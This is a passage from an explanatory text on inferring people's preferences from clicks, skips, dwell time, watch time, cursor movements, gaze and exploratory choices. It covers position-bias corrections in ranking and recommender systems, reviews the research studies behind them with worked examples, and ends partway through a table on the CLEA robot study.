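Recipe A gets more clicks, but people who look at B are three times as likely to click as people who look at A. We can recover this by dividing each recipe's click rate by the probability that people examine it. This probability is an example of a *propensity*, the probability that someone examines an item or acts on it in given circumstances. In practice, developers apply this correction, called *inverse propensity weighting*, to each click during training, so a click on A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1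 clicks, and a click on B counts as 1/0.2, or five.

The correction is accurate only if the propensities are. If people actually examine rank 5 60% of the time, B's appeal is 0.2, the same as A's. Large weights also magnify random variation in clicks. After 100 showings of each recipe, the standard error is about 0.04 for A's estimated appeal and 0.16 for B's. Developers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, which brings back some of the bias. For one person who has seen B twice, the estimate is close to useless, so the method mainly measures what appeals to people on average.

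The *cascade model* makes examination depend on the other items too. A person reads from the top, clicks the first item that appeals to them and leaves. The probability of a click at rank k is then

P(click at rank k) = a_k · (1 − a_1) · (1 − a_2) · … · (1 − a_(k−1))

where a_k is now the appeal of the item at rank k. Suppose a soup with appeal 0.5 is at rank 2. If the recipe above it has appeal 0.2, then 80% of people reach the soup and 40% click it. If the recipe above has appeal 0.6, only 40% reach the soup and 20% click it. The soup's rank and appeal are the same in both cases, but its click rate halves.

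Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested both kinds of model by changing the order of results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model explained clicks at the top ranks best. Models in which attention simply fades with rank, or in which some people click the top result regardless, fitted poorly. This is consistent with Fu and Pirolli's finding that web users read links in order and settle for one that is good enough.

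Choosing the wrong model of how people browse can make the correction for page order less accurate. In *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020), position-based weights produced considerably worse rankings when simulated users behaved in a cascade-like way than when they followed the position-based model. But the plain cascade model is also too simple, since it allows only one click per page and people sometimes go back and click on other results.

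Neither model accounts for an item's appearance. The blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) describes how Google employees tested the effect on clicks of bolding words in a result's title and description. They wanted to know how often people click what catches the eye instead of what is most relevant. Correcting for rank would not remove any such effect.

### What a skip can mean

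We can also use the position-based model to estimate how much to learn from a skip. When someone skips recipe A at rank 1, there is an 88% chance that they saw it and rejected it. When someone skips recipe B at rank 5, there is a 91% chance that they never saw it. By Bayes' rule, skipping B only lowers our estimate of the chance that they would click it if they looked at it from 60% to 55%. Skipping A lowers the same estimate for A from 20% to 2%. A system that counts every skip as a rejection would treat the two skips alike.

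An unseen item may be the one the person wanted, as in Fu and Pirolli's failed sessions. *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) varied the rank of the result people needed. When that result was low on the first page, people searched longer and succeeded less often.

Even when we know that someone saw an item, they may have skipped it because the preview gave them what they needed, not because they disliked it. Somebody who wants to know how long to boil an egg can read "seven minutes" under the title and close the app. Search researchers call leaving satisfied without a click *good abandonment*. In Joachims and colleagues' second experiment, about 40% of queries got no clicks. Some of those students may have found the answer on the results page, and others may have found nothing worth opening.

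What people do next helps to distinguish a page that failed from one that answered the question without a click. If a student clicked nothing, reworded the query and then clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues assumed that the student preferred that result to the top two results of the earlier query. Judges agreed 84% of the time, and about as often when the results were shown in reverse order. In one of their examples, a person searches for "oed", clicks nothing, and then searches for "oxford english dictionary". This person didn't find what they wanted on the first page, whereas someone who reads a cooking time on the results page and leaves has no reason to search again.

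People may also skip an item because they already know it. A cook who makes the same lasagne every month doesn't need to open the recipe, but a system that records only skips would rate their interest in lasagne as low. Others skip an item because they plan to come back to it. Someone might see a slow-cooked lamb dish on Tuesday, decide to cook it, and look up the recipe on Saturday. By then, the log may contain several skips of that dish.

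In music apps, a skip is better evidence that the person noticed the item. A track starts by itself and the listener has to act to end it, so they have almost certainly heard some of it. But the reason for the skip is still unclear. People skip songs they love because they heard them an hour ago, the songs don't suit a run, or they are looking for a particular track.

### Estimating how likely people are to look

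Few companies can track their users' eyes, so most have to estimate propensities from clicks. The most direct method is to move items at random. If the app randomly shows recipe B at rank 1 to some people and at rank 5 to others, its appeal is the same in both places, so any difference in clicks comes from position. In the example, 54% of people would click B at rank 1 and 12% would at rank 5. The ratio of these click rates, 4.5, equals the ratio of the two examination probabilities (90% and 20%), and any other recipe should give the same ratio.

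*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) describes a scheme that swaps the item at rank 1, 3, 5 or 10 with an item from a randomly selected rank. The swaps give some people a worse page.

*Intervention harvesting* avoids this drawback by using changes that have already happened. Companies often compare two ranking systems by giving each to a different group of users, so the same item may appear at different ranks for the same query. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) notes that earlier methods assumed the same propensities for every query, although people probably examine results differently depending on what they are looking for. For example, someone looking for a particular homepage may stop at the top result, while someone planning a holiday may read the whole page.

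Propensities also differ between people. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) point out that existing methods often assume an "average" user. Suppose one cook always reads to the bottom of the page. Her skip at rank 5 is a real rejection, but a system using the average propensity of 20% would assume she probably hadn't seen the result. Niu and colleagues let propensities depend on the user and tested their method on two partly simulated datasets and a real one, with good results. Differences between users matter more for inferring one person's goals than for ranking results for everybody.

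Swaps also don't separate trust bias from examination. If people click more at rank 1 both because they look there and because they trust what they find there, the ratio of 4.5 reflects both. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) argues that most methods combine all these effects into a single number, which makes correcting for several biases together difficult.

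Some newer methods don't use propensities. *A Control Function Framework* adds a term to the click model for the part of an item's position that its features don't explain, which is meant to absorb the effect of position. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) reports that this ranks results better than earlier corrections. It also warns that testing can favor a model that has learned the bias, because developers usually compare models on clicks held back from training, and those clicks have position bias too. The method therefore removes the estimated effect of position from the test clicks as well.

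### What happened on real search logs

*Unbiased learning to rank* is research on training ranking systems from biased clicks. For years, researchers mostly tested their methods on real search results with simulated clicks. They usually generated those clicks with the position-based model or something close to it, so the corrections used the right formula for the bias.

The Chinese search company Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing records of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022. Experts also rated how relevant each result was for about 7,000 queries. The team that released the data tried four well-known corrections, and none clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

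In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected problems in those experiments. The original team had taken its propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and a random ordering of the test results scored higher than all of the team's models. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, estimated the propensities in four ways and trained new models on about 1.8 million sessions.

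All four estimates showed a strong position bias and broadly agreed with each other. Correcting for this bias made the models better at predicting clicks, but hardly affected how well they ranked results, as judged by the experts' ratings. The table gives the ranking scores of models that used the same description of each result. Each score adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, with more weight on higher ranks.

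| How the model learned | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| From each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66, depending on the method |
| From the whole list at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| From pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

For comparison, random order scored 6.69. Changing how the model learned from clicks made much more difference than correcting for position. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores results by matching their words to the query, reached 9.54 without using any clicks. It beat every click-trained model in the study, including some that had the BM25 score as an input.

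The researchers also applied the corrections while training language models from scratch to judge results. One correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30, below the score for random order. The best of these models, trained on whole lists without any correction, scored 8.48.

Hager and colleagues considered several explanations. They could rule out a lack of position bias, which was clearly present. People's behaviour may be more complicated than the position-based model allows. The training data contained only 12.7% of the queries that the experts had rated, and the experts had rated many poor results of a kind that rarely appears in a top ten. Baidu's own ranking may also have been so good that clicks on its results could add little.

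The experts and the users may also have wanted different things. An expert rates how well a page fits a query, but the person who typed the query may have wanted a shorter page, or one they hadn't read yet. If so, a model could have learned what users wanted and still scored low with the experts. Better click predictions don't show that it did, because a model can predict clicks well by learning where people look. Settling the question would take judgements from the users themselves, which the dataset doesn't include.

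### When a good ranking makes worse data

Many companies correct for position with a *two-tower model*, which trains two neural networks together. One estimates an item's relevance from its content. The other estimates the effect of its position and sometimes of other circumstances, such as the type of device. The model adds their outputs and converts the sum to a click probability:

P(click on item d at rank k) = σ(θ_k + γ_d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

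Here θ_k is the effect of rank k and γ_d is the item's relevance. After training, the company ranks items using only the relevance network. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) mentions such models at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex.

Earlier studies had found that the better a company's existing ranking was, the worse two-tower models trained on its clicks performed. Hager and colleagues investigated why and found two separate problems.

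Relevance may not be identifiable from clicks. If recipe A is always at rank 1 and recipe B always at rank 5, we can add any number to θ_1, the effect of rank 1, and subtract it from A's relevance without changing the predicted clicks. We can do the same for rank 5 and B with a different number. The model therefore fits the data equally well whether A or B is the better recipe, and collecting more of the same data won't help.

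Moving items between ranks solves this. Each item needs to appear at only some of the ranks, as long as shared items connect them all. If one recipe has appeared at ranks 1 and 2, and another at ranks 2 and 5, we can compare ranks 1 and 5 through rank 2. Similar items can also connect ranks. If two nearly identical lentil soups appear at different ranks, a model that gives similar items similar relevance can attribute most of the difference in clicks to position.

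Overlap gets harder to find as the model includes more variables. Describing recipes in more detail makes fewer of them count as similar. Adding circumstances multiplies the number of combinations that shared or similar items have to connect. For example, five ranks, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations.

The other problem remains even when relevance is identifiable. The existing ranking does no harm if the model describes people's behaviour correctly, but it can make the errors worse if the model is wrong in some way. Suppose an app knows that certain users are vegetarian and puts lentil dishes at the top of their pages. A developer then trains a new model without that information. The top ranks get more clicks than content can account for in the new model, so training attributes the extra clicks to position. As a result, the new model discounts clicks on the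 lentil dishes too heavily, even though those users wanted them.

Hager and colleagues demonstrated this with a million simulated search sessions. In one test, the existing ranking used 136 features of each result, but the new model had only the first 100. The new model misestimated the effect of position, and its error was larger when the ranking varied less at random. Giving more weight to items at ranks where they seldom appeared removed this extra error, but not the error from the missing features. The weighting had no effect when the ranking never varied. The simulated users followed the two-tower model exactly except for the faults the researchers introduced, so real logs may be harder to correct.

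As an app gets better at predicting which recipes someone will like, it puts those recipes at the top, and the person's clicks there become harder to interpret. To keep learning their tastes, the app has to compromise its ranking by placing some recipes higher or lower than its predictions suggest.

### Pages without a single reading order

All of these methods require a definition of position. In a list of ten links, rank can serve as position because most people start at the top and work down. Even search pages are no longer such simple lists. Search Engine Land describes an eye-tracking study of 471 queries by the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy. When a results page had a special feature, such as a row of products or videos, people looked at it 74% of the time. These features changed the order in which people looked around the page, and that order varied from query to query, so rank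 3 on one page may get much more attention than rank 3 on another.

In a grid, people can move across, down or straight to a bright photograph. Qian, Hu and Chen, with colleagues at Google, argue in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks* (2021) that models with fixed position effects or a fixed reading order hardly apply to such layouts. They instead use a neural network to learn how people examine the page. It doesn't assume that people read in sequence, but it still learns from clicks, so it has the same problem of separating attention from appeal. The rule that people prefer a clicked item to the skipped items above it also has no obvious equivalent in a grid, since a person may reach a photograph without passing the items above it.

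A feed that shows one item at a time removes most of the doubt about whether people saw an item, since they have to pass each one to reach the next. But people who reach the fortieth video probably liked the earlier ones more, or had more time, than people who left after five. If the feed also chooses each video based on how the person reacted to earlier ones, a video's position also depends partly on that person's tastes. Dividing by the average propensity at rank 40 would then correct for the wrong thing. Randomly changing the order would still help, but the app would have to do it separately for people with different histories.

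A chatbot usually gives one answer, so there may be no list of alternatives to skip. The person can skip a paragraph, but the log doesn't show which one. They may also copy a sentence, follow a link or leave, which could be the chat equivalent of good abandonment. Showing two answers side by side lets the person choose between them, but Chang and colleagues found that people read the left one faster, which suggests that position still matters. If someone gives no thumbs-up, the developer has no examination probability to divide by, and some newer reward models treat such answers as unlabelled rather than disliked.

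## Does longer attention mean stronger preference?

The click models in the last section assume that a person either looked at an item or didn't. Logs can also record how much attention an item received. A browser can time how long a page stays open, a script can follow the cursor, and an eye tracker can follow the eyes. If people spent more time on things they wanted more, a developer could use these measurements to estimate how strong a preference is, even for items that nobody clicked.

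### Reading time

In *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (1994), Morita and Shinoda wanted to spare people the work of describing their interests to a filtering program. As Oard and Kim describe the study in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001), eight people read and rated messages on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, for six weeks. They spent longer on the messages they rated higher. In a simulation, a filter that counted every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant did better than one that used people's own ratings. In 1997, Konstan and colleagues repeated the study with volunteers in a more natural setting and found reading time nearly as good as ratings for making recommendations.

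*Implicit Interest Indicators* (Claypool, Le and colleagues, 2001) extended the idea to the web. More than 80 people used a special browser to view over 2,500 pages and rate their interest in them. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings, while mouse clicks did not predict them. But an experiment by Jung in the same year found that clicks were the best indicator and time was a poor one.

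Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, gave seven PhD students laptops with software that logged their ordinary browsing for a fourteen-week semester. Every week the students sorted a selection of the pages they had opened by task and rated how useful each page had been. They named their own tasks, which ranged from dissertation research to buying a mandolin.

Display time varied significantly with usefulness for only one of the seven students. It varied with the task for five of them. One student, for example, kept news pages open longer than shopping pages.

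The study was more likely to detect large effects than small ones. The logging software kept shutting down, so 42% of the display times came only from a server backup, and the researchers had to discard them. Where both records existed, the backup times had almost no correlation with the laptop's (0.013). The students also rated most pages as useful, presumably because they had chosen to open them, so there were few useless pages for comparison.

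### Adjusting for the person or the task

White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, used the same students' logs to test whether display time is a better sign of relevance when the threshold is tailored to the student or the type of task. If a student kept a page open for at least the threshold time, a program treated the page as relevant, added words from it to a search query and searched the students' pages again. The simplest version used a threshold of 11 seconds for everybody. Other versions set a separate threshold for each student (from 4 to 49 seconds), for each type of task (from 4 seconds for job hunting to 29 for teaching), or for each combination of student and task type.

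The table compares these versions with the single threshold after the program had learned from 20 pages. Average precision is higher when relevant pages come nearer the top of the results.

| Threshold set for | Average precision | Relevant pages in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | +20% | +44% |
| Each student | −26% | −20% |
| Each student and task | −8% | −2% |

A student's threshold combines times from all of that student's tasks, which may explain why taking the student into account made the results worse. Different students kept academic pages open for similar times, about 30 seconds on average, but each student's times varied widely from task to task. The effect sizes are rough because no version had more than 14 searches with enough feedback to reach 20 pages, and some thresholds came from very few pages.

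Even when the task is known, dwell time doesn't always show which pages people find useful. In *Using dwell time as an implicit measure of usefulness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked 32 people to save useful pages while working on four tasks, then looked for the dwell time that best separated saved pages from the rest. The best cut-off depended on the type of task. Dwell time alone predicted saving acceptably when people were looking for facts, but poorly when the task was intellectual.

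These results can all be true, because time can track usefulness within every task but not across tasks. Suppose someone keeps useful news pages open for 30 seconds and useless ones for 20, and useful train timetables open for 6 seconds and useless ones for 4. Within either task, time perfectly separates useful pages from useless ones. But a threshold of 11 seconds for both tasks would count every news page as useful and every timetable as useless. Suppose also that the person opens equally many of each, and that a quarter of the news pages and three-quarters of the timetables are useful. Across the whole log, useful pages would then stay open for 12 seconds on average and useless ones for 16, so longer attention would go with lower usefulness.

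Morita and Shinoda's readers were all doing much the same thing with the same type of message, whereas Kelly and Belkin's seven students listed 127 tasks between them. Claypool and colleagues also asked how interesting a page was, while Kelly and Belkin asked how useful it was for a task. A long story about a celebrity's divorce, for example, can be interesting without being useful.

### Other reasons for a long stay

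People take longer to read a long text than a short one, whether or not they like it. They also slow down when something is hard. In *Can search systems detect users' task difficulty?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2010) found that dwell time could help a system detect that someone was struggling with a task. A cook may read a confusing recipe three times because it doesn't explain when to add the eggs, and a system that favors pages people spend longer on would then recommend more confusing recipes.

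A page may be open while nobody is reading it, as when someone leaves a browser tab open overnight. Kelly and Belkin's software timed each page from when a student opened it until the student's next action, so it would have counted a phone call in between as display time. Scrolling and cursor movements help to identify idle tabs, but they don't distinguish a fascinated reader from a confused one, since both may scroll up and down.

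People may also spend little time on something that interests them strongly. Oard and Kim describe an experiment in which every journal article that people printed was relevant, although they had looked at many of these articles only briefly on screen. The readers may have intended to read the articles on paper, where the computer couldn't time their reading.

### Watch time in video apps

Short-video apps can measure watch time precisely because they show one video at a time and record exactly when the person swipes to the next. But as a measure of preference, watch time has *duration bias*: people tend to watch long videos for more seconds than short ones, even if they like both equally.

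Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) documented this in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, using more than 20 billion records from the Chinese app Kuaishou. Over eleven months, the share of long videos the app showed also grew. A recommender optimised for watch time favours long videos, and people's viewing of those videos becomes training data for the next version.

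The *completion ratio*, which is watch time divided by video length, favours short videos because they are easier to finish. Zhan and colleagues instead grouped videos of similar length and ranked each watch time within its group. Each of the three invented views in the table comes first on one of these measures.

| View | Watch time | Completion ratio | Share of views in the same length group that were shorter |
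|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second clip, watched to the end | 10 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| 1-minute video, left halfway | 30 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 5-minute video, left early | 40 seconds | 13% | 30% |

Zhan and colleagues trained a model to predict the rank in the last column, then converted the prediction back into seconds. That suits a company that wants to know how long somebody will watch. Stopping at the rank would make more sense for inferring what the person likes, because converting it to seconds favors long videos again.

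Ranking within a length group still can't distinguish between people who finished the same video. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, examined finished videos on Kuaishou and WeChat and found that people liked or forwarded the longer ones more often. They concluded that finishing a short video is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one. Their method estimates the *counterfactual watch time*, which is how long the person would have watched if the video had been long enough:

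watch time = the smaller of (counterfactual watch time, video length)

If someone leaves a 30-second video after 12 seconds, the counterfactual watch time is 12 seconds. If they finish it, we know only that the counterfactual watch time is at least 30 seconds. To relate this time to interest, Zhao and colleagues assume that each second of a video is less enjoyable than the one before and that people leave when the enjoyment is no longer worth their time, much as in the marginal value theorem.

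This fits two patterns in the data. People replay short videos more than long ones, as if they had wanted more, and most viewers of a 30-second video either skip it almost immediately or finish it. But a longer version doesn't make sense for every video. Someone may love a ten-second joke without wanting it to continue after the punchline.

### Comparing people with themselves and others

Watch time depends on the viewer's habits as well as the video's length, since some people swipe quickly through everything and others let every video run. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, therefore rank each watch time among all viewers of the same video, and also among the same person's watch times for videos of similar length.

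Suppose a woman's watch time for a cooking video is longer than 80% of other viewers' watch times for it, but longer than only 40% of her own watch times for similar videos. To combine these two ranks, Liu and colleagues convert each one to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle (0.84 and −0.25). They add the positions, divide by the square root of 2 and convert the result back to a rank. The combined rank is about 66%, which is mild evidence that she liked the video.

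In a live test, recommendations based on the combined rank increased total watch time by 0.32% and the rate of finishing videos by 1.11%, and reduced skips by 0.86%. People watched slightly more, but all three figures measure watching, so they can't show that the corrected measure is closer to what people want.

Comparing someone's watch time with other viewers' or with their own usual watch time can also remove real information about what they like. If a video is so good that most viewers watch nearly all of it, someone who likes it as much as they do will get a middling rank among them. Similarly, if a person's feed is already full of things they love, another video they love will look average against their usual watch time.

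Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, combined watch time with other evidence on YouTube Shorts. One part of their model predicts each reaction from the video's length, the person's habits and the circumstances of the session. Another part accounts for what the first can't predict by giving every view three scores: how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Likes, dislikes and survey answers help determine the third score. The app ranks videos by the first and third scores, not the second, because an active response may be an angry one.

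The score for watching stayed roughly flat as videos got longer, so the correction for length seems to have worked. But this score was also about the same for videos that people liked and videos that they disliked. The two groups differed most in the score for positive or negative responses. So, at least among videos that received a like or a dislike, corrected watch time contained little information about which one a video received.

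In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewers' enjoyment by 2.67%. It predicted likes and dislikes better than the previous system did, but was slightly worse at predicting which videos people would finish. The correction has a drawback similar to that of ByteDance's comparisons, because it treats real preference as something to remove whenever the model can predict it from video length or habit.

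### Following the cursor

Websites usually can't track where people look, but they can record where the cursor is. In an eye-tracking study, Huang, White and Dumais (2011, *No Clicks, No Problem*) found that cursor position was closely related to gaze, especially on search results pages.

How closely the cursor follows the eyes depends on what people are doing. In a study of 36 people doing 32 search tasks, Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, found that the cursor lagged behind the eyes by about 0.7 seconds on average. Gaze and cursor were furthest apart just after a page loaded and close together when people were aiming at something to click. Some people moved the mouse along as they read, while others left it still. The cursor therefore indicates gaze best just before a click, which the log would record as a sign of interest anyway.

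Cursor data can help even when people don't click. Huang, White and Dumais used it to distinguish searchers who left satisfied ("good abandonment") from those who left frustrated. *Improving Searcher Models Using Mouse Cursor Activity* (White, Huang and colleagues, 2012) added hovering and scrolling to a click model as signs of which results people had examined.

Hover data can change our estimate for recipe B from the previous section, which people had a 20% chance of looking at. We started with a 60% chance that this person would click B if they looked at it, and a skip without cursor data lowered that only to 55%. Now suppose that people hover over half of the recipes they look at but don't click, and that the cursor rests by accident on 5% of the recipes they don't see. If the person hovered over B and didn't click, the chance that they saw it rises from 9% to 50%, and our estimate of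 the chance that they would click if they looked falls to 30%. A system that treated hovering as a weak form of liking would have raised its estimate.

Hovering over something is therefore better evidence that a person looked at it than that they liked it. Phones and tablets usually have no cursor, and the nearest equivalent, the part of the page on the screen, is much less precise.

### How looking enters a choice

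Even perfect records of gaze would need interpretation. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed an account of how looking affects choice. They asked students to rate snack foods and then choose between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

Their *attentional drift-diffusion model* assumes that a person builds up evidence for one option over the other until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero. Every millisecond, it changes by a small amount that depends on where the person is looking:

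while looking at A: change = d · (r_A − θ · r_B) + noise

while looking at B: change = d · (θ · r_A − r_B) + noise

The person picks A if the evidence reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. Here r_A and r_B are the values of the snacks, d sets how fast evidence builds up, and θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack that the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, where they look makes no difference. A θ of 0.3 fitted the students' choices best, so a snack counted for less than a third of its value while they were looking at the other one.

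Suppose someone rates A at 5 and B at 4. With the fitted numbers (d = 0.0002, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per millisecond), the evidence moves towards A by 0.76 per second while they look at A, and towards B by 0.5 per second while they look at B. If they glance back and forth often, the average rate gives a good approximation of their choice.

| Share of looking time spent on A | Average movement towards A per second | Probability of choosing A |
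|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.06 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.13 | 66% |
| 65% | 0.32 | 83% |

When looking time is divided evenly, these probabilities match those from the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.65. Uneven looking gives one option an advantage, which would appear in the formula as a higher reward for that option.

The advantage of looking longer at an option depends on both options' values. If A is worth 8 and B is worth 2, the evidence moves towards A even while the person looks at B, because 30% of 8 is still more than 2. Looking longer at an option makes people more likely to choose it if they like both options, but less likely if they dislike both, because the values are then negative.

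People also differ in how strongly their gaze is linked to their choices. Thomas, Molter and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze bias differences capture individual choice behaviour*, analysed four experiments and found this link in most participants, but its strength varied widely. Participants with a strong link were generally worse at choosing the best option. A system that used an average θ would misjudge many people.

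### Does looking cause the choice?

The model fits people's choices, but that doesn't show that looking changes them. People may look longer at an option because they already prefer it. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. People looked at both about equally at first, then looked more and more at the face they were about to choose. The researchers called this the *gaze cascade* and suggested that people look at what they like and like it more as they look.

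To test whether looking affects liking, researchers controlled how long people saw each of two faces. The faces appeared alternately on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six or more rounds, people chose the face shown for longer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. There was no such effect when both faces appeared in the centre, where people could see them without moving their eyes.

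Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008), in *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*, ran similar tests with foods and posters. People were 6% to 11% more likely to choose an appealing item if they had looked at it for longer. A longer look at an unappealing food made them 7% less likely to choose it. The attentional drift-diffusion model predicts this reversal, but the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like things as they become familiar, does not.

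Other researchers have disputed the role of eye movements. Bird, Lauwereyns and Crawford (2012), in *The role of eye movements in decision making and the prospect of exposure effects*, repeated the experiment with faces and again found that people favoured the one they had seen for longer. They found the same when the faces appeared in the centre, where people did not need to shift their gaze. Nittono and Wada (2009) had already reported that shifting gaze made no difference to preferences among graphic patterns. These results are evidence against the idea that moving the eyes creates a preference, but longer exposure may still create one.

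The gaze cascade has a simpler explanation. Mullett and Stewart (2016), in *Implications of visual attention phenomena for models of preferential choice*, simulated people whose eyes moved at random, and the cascade still appeared. Evidence for an option builds fastest while someone is looking at it, so it usually reaches the threshold for a decision during a look at the option they choose. When researchers line up the records by the moment of choice, gaze therefore seems to shift towards the chosen option.

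It's also unclear how far the effect extends beyond snacks and faces. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, asked people moral questions and prompted them to answer once they had looked long enough at a randomly selected option. People chose that option about 58% of the time. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) found a small effect of this kind in a visual task but none in moral judgements. The 2015 result is also weak evidence that looking causes choices, because the experimenters controlled when people answered, not where they looked. The experimenters may have interrupted people who were already leaning towards the option they were looking at.

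There is also good evidence that preference influences attention. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, found that people choosing among several options looked more at a valuable one, even when they weren't allowed to choose it. So a long look may come from a preference, help produce a choice, or do both within a few seconds.

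A developer who infers preferences from both gaze and choices can easily count the same influence twice. Suppose an app shows two recipes that someone values equally, at 5 points each, but gives one a larger photograph, which draws 60% of their looking time. With the numbers fitted to the snack experiment, they would choose that recipe 67% of the time. A developer who assumed equal looking time would estimate that the recipe was worth about a point more than the other. The longer looks would seem to confirm this estimate, although the photograph caused both the looks and the extra choices. If the app then gave its apparent favourites the largest photographs, later data would appear to support the mistake. Randomly swapping the photograph sizes would reveal the mistake, because the advantage would move with the larger photograph.

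## What can be learned from people who are still finding out what they want?

A system that treats every choice as a preference will misjudge people who choose things just to learn about them. Developers can avoid this by using exploratory choices to learn only which features matter to people, then asking each person for some explicit judgements. Alternatively, they can infer rewards from choices using a model of how people's choices change as they learn.

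### Exploring what a robot can do

Dennler and colleagues used exploratory choices to learn features, with a method they call *contrastive learning from exploratory actions* (CLEA). They had 25 people customise Kuri, a small home robot with an added screen and backpack. The robot's job was to find items around a room, and each participant designed four signals to show that it was idle, that it was searching, that it had the item in its backpack, or that it had found the item but needed help to get it. Each signal combined a video on the screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements.

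Participants could switch freely between answering queries, each of which asked them to pick a favourite from three options, and exploring up to a hundred options at a time. While exploring, they could scroll, filter with search terms and try out any option that looked promising on the robot. Each tryout counted as an exploratory action. On average, a participant made about 73 of them and answered about 15 queries. A tryout took 9 seconds and a query took 27, so exploring produced data three times as fast, and it was already part of designing their signals.

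### From tryouts to features

CLEA divides the options a person was shown into those they explored and those they ignored. Suppose the screen shows sounds A, B, C and D, and the person tries B and D. The method assumes that B and D have something in common that A and C lack. It then forms triplets, each with two options from one group and one from the other: B and D against A, B and D against C, A and C against B, and A and C against D.

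A neural network turns each sound into a list of numbers, which are its features. Training adjusts the network so that the two sounds from the same group end up closer to each other than to the odd one out. The *triplet loss* measures how far the network is from achieving this:

loss = max(d(anchor, partner) − d(anchor, odd one out) + α, 0)

The anchor and partner are the two sounds from the same group, d is the squared distance between their features, and α is the margin by which the odd one out should be farther away. CLEA adds the same loss with the anchor and partner swapped.

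Suppose there is only one feature, with B at 1, C at 2 and D at 3, and that α is 0.1. With B as the anchor, the squared distance is 4 to D and 1 to C, so the loss is 3.1. If training moves D to 1.2, the squared distance from B to D falls to 0.04 and the loss drops to zero.

The loss would be the same if the person had tried A and C and ignored B and D. CLEA therefore learns which behaviours are alike in ways that affect people's choices, but not which ones people like. This means it can still learn from choices made out of curiosity. Someone who tries three barking sounds because they are surprised that the robot barks has still shown that barking is different from beeping.

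CLEA handles options that participants never saw less well. It counts them as ignored, and with up to a hundred options on the screen, participants probably never looked at some of them. They also had to judge options by previews, and the preview for a head movement was a graph of the robot's joint angles.

### Testing the features on other people

Dennler and colleagues then recruited 42 new people, who each completed ten rankings of five behaviours. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a separate reward model to each person's rankings. Each model learned that person's preferences entirely from these explicit rankings, using features derived from the first group's exploration.

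The researchers compared seven sets of features. One came from an untrained neural network with random settings, and another from large models that other developers had trained on video or audio. Two came from networks that learn to compress and rebuild an item, an *autoencoder* (AE) and a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). The VAE also standardises how the features are distributed. The last three came from CLEA alone, CLEA with an AE, and CLEA with a VAE.

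The test used four criteria for good features, taken from a survey by Andreea Bobu and colleagues. The table shows which features did best on each.

| Criterion | Measure | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Accuracy of a neural network at predicting held-out choices | CLEA+AE (97%) | CLEA+AE (95%) | No reliable difference |
| Simplicity | How well a weighted sum of features captures preferences, for five numbers of features | A CLEA version in 4 of 5 | A CLEA version in 5 of 5 | A CLEA version in 4 of 5 |
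| Minimality | The same, with only eight features | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE | CLEA |
| Explainability | Similarity of a person's favourite to the nearest design from the first group | CLEA | CLEA and CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE |

On head movements, the untrained network, CLEA and CLEA+AE were the three most accurate, but none of the seven differed reliably from the others after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The explainability result is also weaker than its name suggests, because nobody in the study saw an explanation.

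On the simplicity measure, CLEA versions won 13 of the 15 comparisons, but that total includes wins by any of the three versions, and CLEA alone won only once. Comparing each autoencoder with and without CLEA is a fairer test of what exploration contributed. The next table shows how often adding CLEA improved the result, counted from the published scores.

| | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
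| CLEA+AE beat AE | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
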